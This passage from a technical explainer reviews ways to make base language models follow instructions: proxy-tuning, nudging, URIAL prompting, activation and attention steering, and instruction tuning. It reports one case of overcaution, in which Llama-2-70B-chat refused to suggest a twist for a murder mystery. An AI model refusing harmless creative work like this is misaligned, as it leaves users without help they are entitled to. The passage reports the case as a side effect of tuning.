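The combination did far better than either model on GSM8K and on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in many subjects. On AlpacaEval 2, it scored the same as the small tuned model, so adding the larger base model did not measurably change how often the judge preferred the responses. This fits the Llama 2 results, where most of the instruction following also came from the small model.

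### Guidance only where the base model is uncertain

Proxy-tuning runs all three models for every token, although it usually leaves the most likely token unchanged. *Nudging* (Fei, Razeghi and Singh, 2024) uses a small tuned model only where it is likely to make a difference. When the probability of the base model's most likely token is below a threshold, usually 30% or 40%, the small model supplies the next word. The base model then continues until its top probability falls below the threshold again. If the small model would finish the response within 16 tokens, the method uses that ending.

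The base model's uncertainty helps predict where the tuned model would choose a different token. Fei and colleagues compared Llama-2-70B with its chat version on maths problems. Where the base model gave its top token a probability below 10%, the two models' top tokens differed more than 90% of the time. The small model supplies whole words because the base model can extend a single token into an unintended word. After the token "Sure", Llama 2 tended to add "ly", and answers that began with "Surely" were usually worse.

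The table shows average scores on 11 benchmarks of maths, reasoning and knowledge, with the sizes of the large and small models in brackets.

| Family | Large base | Small tuned | Large base, nudged | Large tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (70B, 7B) | 33.8 | 42.5 | 57.9 | 56.7 |
| Gemma 2 (27B, 2B) | 12.4 | 55.7 | 70.3 | 74.4 |
| OLMo (7B, 1B) | 28.9 | 31.3 | 40.8 | 39.2 |

In most cases, only about 10% of the tokens came from the small model, and most of those were formatting or phrases such as "Here" and "Great". The gains can still be large. On a task that requires joining the last letters of several words, the Gemma 2 base model solved 6.7% of the problems and the small tuned model 4.7%, but together they solved 86%.

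Nudging also beat proxy-tuning by 5 to 10 points on average in a smaller test. However, Fei and colleagues limited proxy-tuning to tokens that were among the 100 most likely for all three models, which may have weakened it.

The method does worse when the small model has skills that the large base model lacks. Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved 73.3% of GSM8K problems alone, but only 68.5% were solved when it guided the 70B base model. Fei and colleagues attribute this to Llama 3's extensive post-training, which improved maths and reasoning as well as format. Letting the base model write most of the answer can then lose some of what the small model learned from tuning.

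Another failure came from a request for a sentence of praise in which every word starts with Y. Llama-2-70B began "You are a young, yummy, yogic" and then started repeating itself. With nudging, it wrote "You are a helpful assistant", copying its prompt. The small model couldn't do the task either, and its opening words led the base model away from a partly correct attempt.

### When guidance lowers the score

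Gan, Li and Luo (2026), in *To Intervene or Not*, tested nudging more widely. They used small tuned models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families to guide base models of 8 to 9 billion parameters from the same families on six benchmarks. Results depended strongly on which tuned model was paired with which base model. Guidance from the tuned Qwen3-1.7B lowered the scores of Qwen3-8B-Base on every benchmark and had mixed effects on the other two base models.

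Pairs generally did worse when more than about 20% of the tokens came from guidance. On the first 100 GSM8K problems tested, Llama-3.1-8B scored 11% alone, 59% with guidance from Gemma, which supplied about 15% of the tokens, and 27% with guidance from Qwen, which supplied about 22%. The link between frequent guidance and low scores was statistically significant on three of the six benchmarks.

Gan and colleagues' explanation is that the small model may also be unreliable where the base model is uncertain. If it inserts a plus sign where the calculation needs a minus, the base model continues from the mistake, becomes uncertain again and receives more guidance. Differences in vocabulary did not predict which pairs would fail. Frequent guidance seems to be a symptom of the failures rather than their cause, since stopping it after 15% of the tokens lowered the GSM8K scores of all four pairs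 they tested this way.

Their remedy, BlendIn, mixes the two models' probabilities at uncertain positions:

p′(w) = a · p_guide(w) + (1 − a) · p_base(w)

The weight a is mainly the guide's highest probability divided by the sum of both models' highest probabilities. If these are 60% for the guide and 30% for the base model, a is about 0.67. It rises slightly if the base model gives some probability to the guide's top token.

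The method then picks the most likely token in the mixture. If each model gives little probability to the other's top token, this is the top token of whichever model gives its own the higher probability. Since blending applies only where the base model's top probability is below 40%, the method will often pick the guide's top token, and the result will be the same as with nudging.

That may be why the gains were small. The largest improvement Gan and colleagues report, 50%, was a rise from 10% to 15% on 100 safety prompts. On the full test sets, blending added between 0 and 2 percentage points for the three pairs they tested, all within the margin of error. The paper also reports two different scores for Llama guided by Qwen on the full GSM8K test, 29% in one place and 12% in another, apparently with the same settings.

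Directly tuned models remained well ahead in maths. The best guided pair scored 67% on the 100 GSM8K problems, while the directly tuned versions of the Llama and Gemma base models scored 87% and 86%.

### What the large model avoids and what it still needs

These methods leave the large model's weights unchanged, but their guidance comes from a small tuned model. That guidance depends on the request and the text so far because the small model learned to respond to both during tuning. The methods therefore show that the effect of tuning can be transferred to another model during generation, but not that a base model can achieve it without tuning.

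Borrowing the difference from a smaller model can save a lot of training time. To build a specialist in GSM8K problems, Liu and colleagues tuned the 7B model in 2 hours and 35 minutes. On the same hardware, tuning the 70B model took more than 39 hours, even with LoRA, which saves computation by training only a small set of added weights. But the 70B LoRA model solved 63.0% of the problems, compared with 53.9% for the proxy-tuned 70B model.

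Despite this saving, proxy-tuning needs more memory and computation for every response. A 70B model and its two 7B helpers together hold 84 billion weights in memory. When the models ran one after another, generation took about 1.5 times as long as with a directly tuned model at 70B, and 2.4 times as long at 13B. Running them in parallel on separate GPUs nearly removed the delay but required more hardware.

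Mitchell and colleagues had the small tuned model propose several tokens, which the two base models then checked together. This raised the speed from 6.1 to 15.1 tokens a second on one dataset without changing the output. Nudging slows decoding even less, adding about 15% to the running time with Llama 2. The byte-level version is slower because the models have to predict one byte at a time, and an English token averages about 4.5 characters.

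Proxy-tuning also needs the large model's logits, which commercial services often withhold. OpenAI's interface to GPT-3.5 returned probabilities for only the five most likely tokens, so Liu and colleagues could steer only its answers to multiple-choice questions. Using a small model trained on recent news, they raised GPT-3.5's accuracy on questions about current events from 54.2% to 56.5%.

The small model's errors are harder to remove, because it is normally trained to answer alone, not to correct a larger model. *CPT* (2024) addresses this by including the large model's output when training the small one, while keeping the large model's weights fixed. *Logit Arithmetic Elicits Long Reasoning Capabilities Without Training* (2025) uses a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model to guide Qwen2.5-32B. Without further training of the small model, borrowing the difference improved the larger model's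 results on six benchmarks by 21.5% in relative terms. Training the small model on preferences between the two models' outputs, to correct the large model's mistakes, raised the gain to 24.2%.

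## Steering through prompts and internal activations

Proxy-tuning and nudging can fit their guidance to each request because a small tuned model runs alongside the large one. A base model can do some of this without a second model. The user can put text before the request that shows what an answer looks like, or add a vector to the model's activations, the numbers that the network computes as it processes a text. Like an output bias, both methods leave the weights fixed, but they act before the model computes its logits.

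### Changing what produces the logits

Guardieiro, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Instruction Following by Boosting Attention of Large Language Models*, write out where each method enters the computation. A transformer, the usual kind of language model, keeps a list of numbers called a hidden state for every token. Each layer updates these states in two steps. Attention mixes in information from earlier tokens, with weights that depend on the tokens themselves, and a feedforward network then transforms the result. After the last layer, the model multiplies the latest token's hidden state h by a matrix W and adds a constant b to get the logits:

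z = W·h + b

A fixed output bias adds the same numbers to z whatever the text is. A prompt changes h instead, because every later token can attend to it at every layer. One can still express its effect as a per-token bias:

log p(w | prompt, request, text so far) − log p(w | request, text so far)

But the base model computes this bias afresh for each request and each position, which a fixed list of numbers cannot do.

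Adding a vector v to h after the last layer shifts the logits by W·v. This shift is the same for every text, so it is another fixed output bias. (Many models rescale h before the multiplication, which makes the match approximate.) A vector added at an earlier layer can have different effects on different texts, because it passes through the remaining layers, which are not linear. Suppose a later layer contains a unit that outputs max(0, s), and that s is −3 in a football report and 1 in a recipe. A vector that raises s by 2 leaves the output at 0 in the football report but raises it from 1 to 3 in the recipe.

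### A fixed prompt with three examples

*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) introduced URIAL, a prompt of 1,011 tokens. Its preamble describes the text as a list of conversations between a person and an AI assistant, and includes instructions for the assistant to be helpful, honest and safe. Three queries with answers follow, about types of renewable energy, how a detective can get a confession without violating a suspect's rights, and the best way to torture a friend who stole money. The user's request comes last. After these examples, an answer is a natural continuation of the document, such as a recipe if the user asks for tiramisu.

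Lin and colleagues wrote the answers in the style of ChatGPT, with a friendly opening, numbered points where they fit and a closing summary. The answer about torture is a refusal that expresses sympathy and suggests going to the authorities. Because the prompt never changes, a server can process it once and reuse the stored result for every request.

In a test of the URIAL prompt, GPT-4 scored responses to 800 ordinary instructions on five qualities, each from 1 to 5, and ChatGPT scored the safety of responses to 200 harmful ones. Llama-2-7B averaged 2.90 with a bare template, 3.18 with plainly written examples, and 3.72 with the examples most similar to each request, retrieved from a set of 800,000 instructions. With URIAL it averaged 4.33, so the style of the examples seems to matter more than their relevance. Meta's chat version of the model scored 4.47.

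Stronger base models scored higher with the URIAL prompt than their tuned versions did. Lin and colleagues report that Mistral-7B scored 4.63 with URIAL and its tuned version 4.44, while Llama-2-70B scored 4.74 with URIAL and its chat version 4.67. Some of the tuned models' errors look like side effects of tuning. The tuned Mistral answered that Facebook's parent company had not changed its name, while the base model with URIAL gave the new name. Llama-2-70B-chat refused to suggest a twist for a murder mystery.

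The averages partly reflect the choice of examples. Llama-2-7B's safety score was 1.57 with the bare template and 4.29 with URIAL, whose examples include a refusal. Adding five more examples, one about safety, raised this score to 4.97 but lowered the other five scores. Lin and colleagues accept that tuning may still be necessary for coding, maths and agents.

### Where prompted base models fall behind

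The results were less favourable on MT-Bench, where each question has a follow-up. In *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) compared nine base models prompted with URIAL to their official tuned versions. The table shows scores out of ten for five of the nine.

| Model | First answer, URIAL | First answer, tuned | Second answer, URIAL | Second answer, tuned |
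|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 7.49 | 7.31 | 5.86 | 6.39 |
| Llama-2-70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
| Llama-3-8B | 6.84 | 8.29 | 4.65 | 7.42 |
| Llama-3-70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

URIAL scored higher than tuning on first answers only for the top two models, both of which Lin and colleagues had used. Over both answers, every tuned model scored higher than its base model with URIAL. The average gap grew from 0.09 points for Llama-2-70B to 2.34 for Llama-3-70B, mostly because the tuned version's average rose from 7.20 to 8.74.

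Some of URIAL's success came from its decoding settings. Its code always picks the most likely token and lowers the scores of tokens that have already appeared, a penalty much like one of Hewitt and colleagues' three rules. With these settings, Mistral-7B-v0.2 scored 6.61 on first answers without examples and 7.00 with URIAL. The base model's score depended heavily on the temperature, while the tuned model did about equally well with every setting Zhao and colleagues tried.

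Still, the examples did something that a fixed bias could not. In one experiment, Zhao and colleagues changed how the questions and answers in the prompt fitted together. These are the scores of Llama-3.1-8B on first answers:

| Contents of the prompt | Three examples | Six examples |
|---|---|---|
| Questions with their own answers | 6.95 | 7.81 |
| Answers without questions | 6.83 | 6.98 |
| No examples | 6.25 | 6.25 |
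| Each answer moved to another question | 5.69 | 2.13 |
| Questions without answers | 4.48 | 5.10 |

With six examples, pairing the answers with the wrong questions lowered the score by more than five points, although the prompt contained the same questions and answers. The model evidently learned from the mismatched pairs that an answer need not fit its question. With three examples, answers alone worked nearly as well as complete pairs. Prompting with answers alone resembles response tuning, which also leaves out the instructions.

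### More examples and longer conversations

Long context windows can fit many more examples, about 50 for Mistral-7B-v0.2 and over 200 for Llama-3.1-8B. Zhao and colleagues drew them from SkillMix, a set of 4,000 carefully made instructions with responses. Scores on first answers rose up to about 20 examples and then levelled off, and Llama-3.1-8B did slightly worse with more than 100.

Choosing examples carefully helped more than adding them. Zhao and colleagues tried 100 candidates as a fourth example and kept the best, which raised Llama-3.1-8B's first-answer score on MT-Bench from 6.95 to 7.61. Two more examples chosen the same way raised it to 7.81, compared with 8.27 for the tuned version. Since they used MT-Bench questions to choose the examples, some of this gain may be specific to that test. The length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, which they did not use to choose examples,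 rose from 7.28% to 8.61% with the fourth example and fell to 8.19% with all six.

Follow-up questions remained the main weakness. Adding more single-turn examples made second answers worse, eventually worse than with no examples. Examples that included a follow-up raised Llama-3.1-8B's second-answer score from 5.31 to as much as 6.71, but the tuned version scored 7.73. Going from three two-turn examples to six brought no further gain.

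Zhao and colleagues also tuned both models on the same SkillMix examples. For first answers, prompting and tuning worked about equally well on Mistral with up to 50 examples. On Llama-3.1-8B, prompting was better between 3 and 30 examples, and tuning needed at least 2,000 to catch up. For second answers, tuning was clearly better, although its training data contained no follow-up questions either. A few examples in a prompt can therefore replace a small amount of tuning for single questions, but the benefits of tuning extend to conversations and grow with more data.

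### From an instruction to a vector

Activation steering replaces the text of an instruction with a vector. Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models Through Activation Steering*, compute one for each instruction, such as "write the answer in JSON":

1. They write many requests in two versions, with and without the instruction. One request asks for facts about the footballer Lionel Messi.
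2. The model reads both versions, and they record its hidden state at the last token, at a chosen layer.
3. They subtract the state without the instruction from the state with it and average the differences over all requests, so that whatever is specific to Messi largely cancels out. They then rescale the result to length 1, which gives a direction u.
4. When the model responds to a new request, they add c·u to the hidden state of every token at that layer.

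For format instructions, they set the strength c to m − h·u, where h·u measures how far the current hidden state h already points in the direction u, and m is the average of h·u over requests that contained the instruction. If m is 12, a current value of 5 gives a c of 7, while a current value of 12 gives a c of 0 and changes nothing. They choose the layer by trying several on separate requests and checking that the text stays fluent.

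The main tests used tuned versions of Phi-3 Mini, Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and Mistral 7B on prompts from IFEval. Without the format instruction in the prompt, the models complied by accident about 10% of the time, for example by writing a sentence that happened to have no commas. The vectors raised this to about 30%. Writing the instruction in the prompt was much more effective, with compliance between 60% and 90% before steering, and adding the vectors clearly helped two of the four models.

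One advantage of controlling length with a vector is that its strength is adjustable. Stolfo and colleagues computed a vector from instructions to be brief and applied it to Phi-3. The model's plot for a film about dreams and superpowers shrank from 324 words without steering to 203 at a strength of 10, 81 at 20 and 23 at 40. At a strength of 20, the vector also made the model more likely to obey limits of one to five sentences.

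Vectors for particular words needed only 20 examples each and made the models include a requested word more often. Forbidding a word was harder. The vector from "do not use this word" raised the word's logit, presumably because the word appears in the instruction. Stolfo and colleagues instead subtracted the vector for including the word, which worked.

Averaging also removes details needed to follow some instructions. In one group of IFEval prompts, the response has to end with a particular sentence, which differs from prompt to prompt. The average difference can steer the model toward a special ending, but it probably doesn't preserve the required words. Although steering led to repetition or nonsense in a few cases, on average it lowered the quality of the responses about as much as writing out the instruction did.

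Stolfo and colleagues then applied vectors from the tuned Gemma 2 models to their base versions. Compliance with format instructions improved both with and without the instruction in the prompt, and for the 2-billion-parameter model, the tuned version's vectors worked better than the base model's own. A base model evidently represents such constraints in much the same way as its tuned version. But Stolfo and colleagues use "instruction" to mean a constraint on some other request. The JSON vector makes the output look like JSON, but it doesn't make a base model answer requests in general. A model asked for a recipe could satisfy the constraint by listing more recipe requests in JSON.

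### Responses that only half comply

In *SAIF* (2025), He, Zhao and colleagues test vectors for whole tasks, such as translating a sentence into French. They use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a hidden state into a few active features out of tens of thousands. For each task, they phrase the instruction in six ways, in several languages, and look for features that activate when it is present. They then add the 15 most responsive features to the hidden state, each at its average strength.

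GPT-4o-mini judged that the tuned Gemma 2 2B fully followed the instruction to translate into French in about 23% of cases, and at least partly in 64%, when the instruction was missing from the prompt. When the instruction was in the prompt, the success rate was 75%. In one partial success, the model introduced a French translation of a Greek sentence but then wrote mostly English. Even a full success could be a poor translation. For example, one French translation of a Chinese sentence left out the statement that a soup was inedible.

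The feature most clearly related to French had no effect on its own. Steering hardly worked with fewer than five features, and performance fell with more than 15. Adding the features at the last layer worked best. One layer earlier, the share of at least partial successes fell from 64% to 33%, and at still earlier layers the model mostly repeated itself.

Applying the vector at the last layer probably explains much of the partial compliance. No later layers can adapt it to the text, so it acts almost like a fixed output bias. One of the strongest features mainly raises the logits of "French", "France" and "Paris". Such a bias can easily make a model mention French, but a translation needs different words for every sentence.

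### Attention and over-steering

Another approach keeps the written instruction and makes the model attend to it more. Guardieiro and colleagues multiply the attention weights on the instruction's tokens by a factor M in every layer, then rescale all weights to sum to one. If the instruction receives 10% of the attention and M is 10, its share becomes 1 / (1 + 0.9), or about 53%. Because the instruction is still text, the model can interpret it in the context of the request, which it cannot do with an average vector.

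Guardieiro and colleagues tested this on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with tasks such as expressing an emotion or adopting a persona. On the tasks where a written instruction worked better than vectors, the instruction alone succeeded 90% of the time, the boosted instruction 93%, and the best vector 40%. The boost never did much harm in these tests, but the researchers had chosen M for each task on separate examples and rejected settings that made the text incoherent.

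Without such a search, the damage can be severe. Kang and Kim (2026), in *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection*, use the term over-steering for cases where too much emphasis on the instruction makes the rest of the response worse. They tested two earlier methods, PASTA and SpotLight, that also shift attention toward the instruction. The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on IFEval and on maths problems that require a specific output format.

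| Method | IFEval | Maths, right format | Maths, right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 73.5% | 79.2% | 82.7% |
| PASTA, default strength | 66.7% | 99.2% | 48.1% |
| SpotLight, default strength | 59.7% | 98.8% | 38.0% |
| SpotLight, adjusted strength | 76.3% | 95.4% | 78.7% |
| Kang and Kim's method | 78.8% | 99.1% | 86.9% |
| Examples in the prompt | 74.8% | 98.9% | 87.1% |

At its default strength, SpotLight got nearly every answer into the right format but more than halved the number of correct ones. Kang and Kim avoid this by also computing the unsteered prediction at each step. They accept the steered model's top token only if its unsteered probability is at least half that of the unsteered model's top token. Otherwise they steer half as many layers and try again, until a token passes or no layers are left. This slowed generation by about 16%, but on the maths problems, putting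 a few worked examples in the prompt did just as well.

The check suits tuned models, the only kind tested. At the start of the answer, a base model might give the title "Tiramisu" a probability of 1% and its most likely token 50%. The title would need at least 25% to pass, so the check would reject the change that turns the output into an answer.

### What steering costs a base model

*On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2026) compared base and tuned versions of four models. Each model had to respond to a general prompt, such as "Tell a story", and include one of 60 concepts, such as carrots. The study tested prompting, light fine-tuning on 400 sentences about the concept, and three kinds of activation steering. A larger model judged each response on the concept, fluency and fit to the prompt.

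Steering base models strongly enough to introduce a concept made their text much less fluent and less relevant to the prompt. When steered toward carrots, SmolLM3-3B kept repeating that if you are a carrot, then you are a carrot. Prompting and fine-tuning introduced concepts more reliably and with less damage. Steering did better only when the goal was to remove something, in this case toxicity.

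The tuned models kept following the prompt, and the vector had little effect. This seems to conflict with Stolfo and colleagues' gains, which also came from tuned models. The tasks may explain the difference, since almost any story can be written in lowercase, but writing about carrots leaves less room for the story's original subject. Stolfo and colleagues also chose the layer separately for each format constraint.

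A strong enough vector can also stop a tuned model from following instructions and writing fluently. In *Steerable by Design* (2026), an instruction-tuned version of Pythia-2.8B scored 1.11 for including the concept at the vector strength that maximized that score, but only 0.15 for following the instruction and 0.03 for fluency. With a prompt instead of a vector, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct scored 1.19 for including the concept and SmolLM3-3B 1.21.

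Perplexity did not reflect this damage, as in Yang and Klein's test of word lists. Macocco and colleagues found no correlation between perplexity and fluency, but a correlation of 0.81 between fluency and the share of distinct words in a text. People agreed only moderately with their judge's scores for following the prompt, so those scores are less reliable than its scores for fluency.

### Steering a base model into reasoning

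The most successful steering of base models so far uses several vectors and switches between them. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) take models trained to reason at length before answering and sort the sentences of their reasoning into 5 to 15 types, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal. For each type, they train a vector that makes the base model more likely to write what the reasoning model would have written.

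During generation, the base model and the reasoning model each predict the next token. If they agree, the software outputs that token. If they disagree, it uses the reasoning model's hidden state to determine which type of step is due and adds the matching vector to the base model's activations. The base model then chooses the token. A small trained network sets the vector's strength.

Four of the reasoning models were trained by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its own attempts. For these, the method closed about 76% of the gap to the reasoning model on three maths benchmarks while steering only about 5% to 12% of the tokens. It closed only 11% of the gap for four models that had learned by imitating a stronger model's written reasoning. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use steps it already knows, while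 imitation teaches it new ones.

The comparison is fairest for the largest models, where both kinds of training started from Qwen2.5-32B and produced similar scores. On MATH500, steering raised the base model's score from 61.1% to 81.8% with a guide trained by reinforcement learning, and from 61.0% to 66.4% with one trained by imitation. The guides scored 95.8% and 97.5%, respectively. Among the smaller models, those trained by reinforcement learning had often improved less, which left a smaller gap for steering to close. Venhoff and colleagues also acknowledge that better vectors might recover more of what imitation teaches.

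Both the choice of vector and its direction matter. In tests with two of the models trained with reinforcement learning, the full method closed about 77% of the gap. Picking the type of step at random reduced this to 20–28%, and replacing the vectors with random ones of the same size made the base model perform worse than it did without steering. The vectors therefore draw on something specific in the base model. It is uncertain how much of this comes from ordinary text, because all four base models in this group belong to the Qwen2.5 family, whose pretraining data includes text from an earlier tuned model.

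The base model also relies on the reasoning model to determine when to check a result or set a subgoal, so the reasoning model has to run beside it for every token, as the small tuned model does in proxy-tuning. The reasoning model supplies much less information than that tuned model, only when to steer, which of at most 15 vectors to add, and how strongly. But these choices depend on the problem and the text so far, and the reasoning model learned to make them through training that changed its weights.

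## What instruction tuning changes

With instruction tuning, the base model's own weights supply the guidance that proxy-tuning takes from a second model. The model learns to predict the next token, as in pretraining, but each training text contains an instruction and a good response to it.

### One training example

In Hewitt and colleagues' experiments, each training text has the same layout: a token that marks the beginning, a label for the user's turn, the instruction, a label for the assistant's turn, the response and the end-of-text token. For k pairs of instructions and responses, training minimises

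L = (1/k) · Σᵢ −log p(responseᵢ | instructionᵢ)

By the chain rule, each term is a sum over the tokens of the response, including the end-of-text token. The instruction is only context, so the model isn't trained to predict it. This choice is common but not essential. Hewitt and colleagues cite Shi and colleagues (2024), who got better results by training on the instruction's tokens as well.

In the earlier example with logits of 2, 1 and 0, the base model starts its reply to the tiramisu request with "Give" 67% of the time, "Thanks" 24% and "Ingredients" 9%. Suppose the training response starts with "Ingredients". The loss at this position is −ln 0.09, or about 2.4, and its derivative with respect to the logit of token i is

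gᵢ = p(i) − 1 if i is the token in the training response, and p(i) otherwise

The derivatives are 0.67 for "Give", 0.24 for "Thanks" and −0.91 for "Ingredients". If training could change the logits directly, subtracting these derivatives would make the logits 1.33, 0.76 and 0.91, and the probabilities 45%, 25% and 30%.

The same calculation applies at every position of the response. At the last position, the correct token is end-of-text. A base model that has just finished a recipe might give this token a probability of only 2%, so the derivative is −0.98, close to the largest possible correction. The training text already contains the whole response, so the network can compute all these predictions in one pass.

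Hewitt and colleagues averaged the loss over 64 examples for each weight update, so tuning on LIMA's 1,030 examples takes about 16 updates per pass. They tried between 5 and 20 passes, or at most about 320 updates.

How the loss is averaged affects performance. If a batch contains a 10-token answer and a 1,000-token recipe, averaging within each response gives the two equal weight, while counting every token equally gives the recipe 99% of the weight. In *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) traced much of a performance gap between two training set-ups to this difference, and generally got better results when every token counted equally.

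### Why the change reaches other requests

Training changes the logits only through the weights that produce them. In the last step of the network, z = W·h + b, the hidden state h summarises the text so far. One update of size η on W changes the logit of token i, for another text with hidden state h′, by

−η · gᵢ · (h · h′)

The other text therefore gets the same correction, scaled by how similar its hidden state is to the one in training. Suppose η and h·h are both 1. If h·h′ is 0.8 at the start of a reply to a request for a moussaka recipe, the logit of "Ingredients" rises by 0.73, although moussaka never appeared in training. If h·h′ is 0.1 in the middle of a football report, the logit rises by only 0.09. Training also changes the earlier layers, which complicates the calculation, but for small updates the effect still depends on how similarly the network processes the two texts.

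A fixed bias, by contrast, applies the full correction to every text, so "Tiramisu" reappeared throughout the recipe. The biases that BOLT finds for one response have no effect on any other request. When texts share weights, a correction to one spreads to similar texts, and pretraining largely determines which texts the network treats as similar.

This also suggests why training on varied examples produces general behavior. Responses start with different words, such as "Ingredients", "Photosynthesis" or "Dear", so the corrections that favor particular openings partly cancel on an unrelated request. But the corrections against writing another request or continuing after the answer are mostly consistent across examples, so they add up.

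### Training on responses alone

Hewitt and colleagues separate two things that instruction tuning could teach a model. The first is that the user's text is a request to carry out, not a pattern to continue, and the second is what good responses look like. Training on the end-of-text token also teaches the model when to stop.

Hewitt and colleagues tested whether a model needs to see which response belongs to which instruction. They replaced every instruction in LIMA with an empty string and kept the labels, the responses and the end-of-text token. This response tuning minimises −log p(response | empty string), so it directly teaches only what responses look like and where they end. They had expected the model to produce nonsense and ran the experiment only to confirm that the method didn't work.

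When tuned only on responses, Llama-2-7B won 43.3% of comparisons with the same model tuned on instruction-response pairs, and OLMo-7B-Feb2024 won 43.7%. The untuned models won 2.4% and 4.7%. Training on pairs therefore helps, but a model can learn to follow instructions reasonably well without them.

Two controls make simpler explanations unlikely. Some responses start by rephrasing the instruction, which could teach the connection indirectly. When GPT-4 identified and rewrote 99 such responses, OLMo's win rate barely changed, from 43.7% to 43.3%. The words "user" and "assistant" in the labels could also suggest a conversation, but Llama's win rate fell only to 41.8% with the labels "A" and "B".

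The likely reason is that a base model already tends to rank an instruction's own response above a response to something else. In the earlier example with made-up numbers, another line of sample queries was 10⁴⁸ times as likely as a good tiramisu recipe. If training multiplied the weight of everything that reads like an answer by 10⁵⁰, the recipe would become 100 times as likely as the sample queries, and its lead over an explanation of photosynthesis would stay the same. In this idealised picture, response tuning reweights the base model's outputs by a score that doesn't depend on the request.

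### Training on one narrow task

LIMA's responses still cover many subjects and have the style of good answers. Hewitt and colleagues removed this variety and style too by training on one kind of task at a time. The inputs were requests for short Python programs, school maths problems, poem titles, dish names, or the ratings of two chess players, each paired with a matching output. The table shows win rates against the LIMA-tuned version of the same model.

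| Training data | Examples | Llama-2-7B | OLMo-7B-Feb2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| Python programs | 374 | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| School maths | 1,000 | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| Poems | 571 | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| Recipes | 1,000 | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| Chess games | 1,000 | 2.1% | 6.3% |

(The paper's introduction gives the 23.7% for poetry, but the detailed results give it for school maths.)

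A model tuned on poems does not answer every request with a poem. The model tuned on recipes, when asked how US states got their names, wrote a hyphenated list like the ingredient lists in its training data, but the entries explained that Connecticut is named after a river and Delaware after a governor. Tuning on four of the five tasks produced models that could answer many unrelated requests, so instruction tuning does not need to show the full range of good responses either.

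The maths model evidently applied what it had learned about ending an answer more widely than what it had learned about content. On instructions that resembled its training problems, it used the notation of the maths data. On most others, that style largely disappeared, but the answers still ended with four hash signs and a number, as every training solution does.

Not every kind of tuning teaches a model to follow instructions. A model tuned on chess games answered almost every request with a chess game, even though its training texts had the same labels and end-of-text token as the other datasets. Hewitt and colleagues suspect this is because nearly all chess games begin with one of a few moves. Under the update rule, the corrections at the start of the response then all favor the same tokens and don't cancel, much like a fixed bias. The inputs are also just two ratings, which don't resemble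 a request.

These results support the view that tuning reveals an ability the base model already has. Maths problems don't teach a model where Connecticut got its name, or that a question about names calls for an explanation. But the best single-task Llama model still lost about three quarters of its comparisons with a model trained on only 1,030 examples. The single-task model did about as well as the base model with three hand-written rules. The experiments show that a basic ability to answer requests is easy to bring out, but they don't show how much training a good assistant needs.

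They also mean that a developer who tunes a model only to write Python may have made a general chatbot by accident. Hewitt and colleagues recommend testing such a model as a general chatbot before release.

### From FLAN to Olmo 3

Early instruction tuning used academic tasks. In 2021, Google introduced FLAN, a model with 137 billion weights tuned on more than 60 language datasets rewritten as instructions, according to *A Survey on Large Language Models with some Insights on their Capabilities* (2025). After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, attention shifted to requests that users might make. Alpaca used 52,000 examples in 2023. LIMA ("Less Is More for Alignment") got strong results the same year with about 1,000, on the theory that tuning need not teach anything fundamentally new.

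Researchers still disagree about the right amount of data, as *Optimising Language Models for Downstream Tasks* (2025) notes, but recent open recipes use far more than LIMA. *Olmo 3* describes 2.15 million prompts for this stage, about 2,000 times as many. They include about 302,000 from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and 228,000 examples of using tools such as web search. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) reuses this instruction data.

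Lambert and colleagues found that average scores kept improving as they added data, up to the full Tülu 3 set, although scores on TruthfulQA fell. For Llama-3.1-8B, the average over 12 tests was 60.1 with the new data, compared with 48.3 for a Llama 3 model of the same size tuned on the earlier Tülu 2 data. The training took six hours on 32 GPUs. They also left out one kind of data at a time:

| Data left out | AlpacaEval 2 | IFEval | GSM8K | Safety |
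|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.4 | 72.8 | 76.2 | 93.1 |
| WildChat conversations | 7.5 | 70.1 | 75.8 | 95.2 |
| Persona-based tasks | 13.5 | 53.6 | 76.8 | 93.9 |
| Maths | 12.0 | 70.6 | 64.1 | 93.5 |
| Safety | 12.4 | 71.0 | 76.9 | 74.7 |

Each kind of data mainly affects the test that resembles it. GPT-4o wrote the persona-based tasks as requests that different imaginary people might make, including about 30,000 with constraints of the 25 kinds that IFEval checks. Some of the 19-point gain on IFEval therefore comes from practice on the same kinds of constraints. At the end of this stage, the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 scored 81.7% on IFEval but only 27.4% on IFBench, whose constraints were new to it, though IFBench may also be harder.

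Adding data that improves one skill can hurt another. In a trial with OLMo 2, adding WildChat to a basic mix of 100,000 examples raised the AlpacaEval score from 5.8 to 19.2 and changed most other scores by only a few points. Adding examples with precise constraints raised IFEval from 61.7 to 74.1 but lowered HumanEval from 23.2 to 14.6.

The same data also gives very different results on different base models. After training on the full Tülu 3 set, Llama-3.1-8B scored 31.5% on MATH, a set of competition problems, Qwen2.5-7B scored 49.4%, and a version of Qwen2.5 with extra maths in its pretraining scored 56.4%. Leaving the maths examples out of tuning lowered Llama's score by only 8 points, so what a model learned before tuning mattered more here than the tuning data did.

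The Olmo team gained a little more by tuning the base model on long written reasoning before tuning it on instructions with direct answers. In a test with an intermediate version, this order raised the average score from 44.5 to 47.8, mostly through better results on maths, coding and science questions. The answers stayed short, with no traces of the earlier reasoning format.

### Changes inside the model

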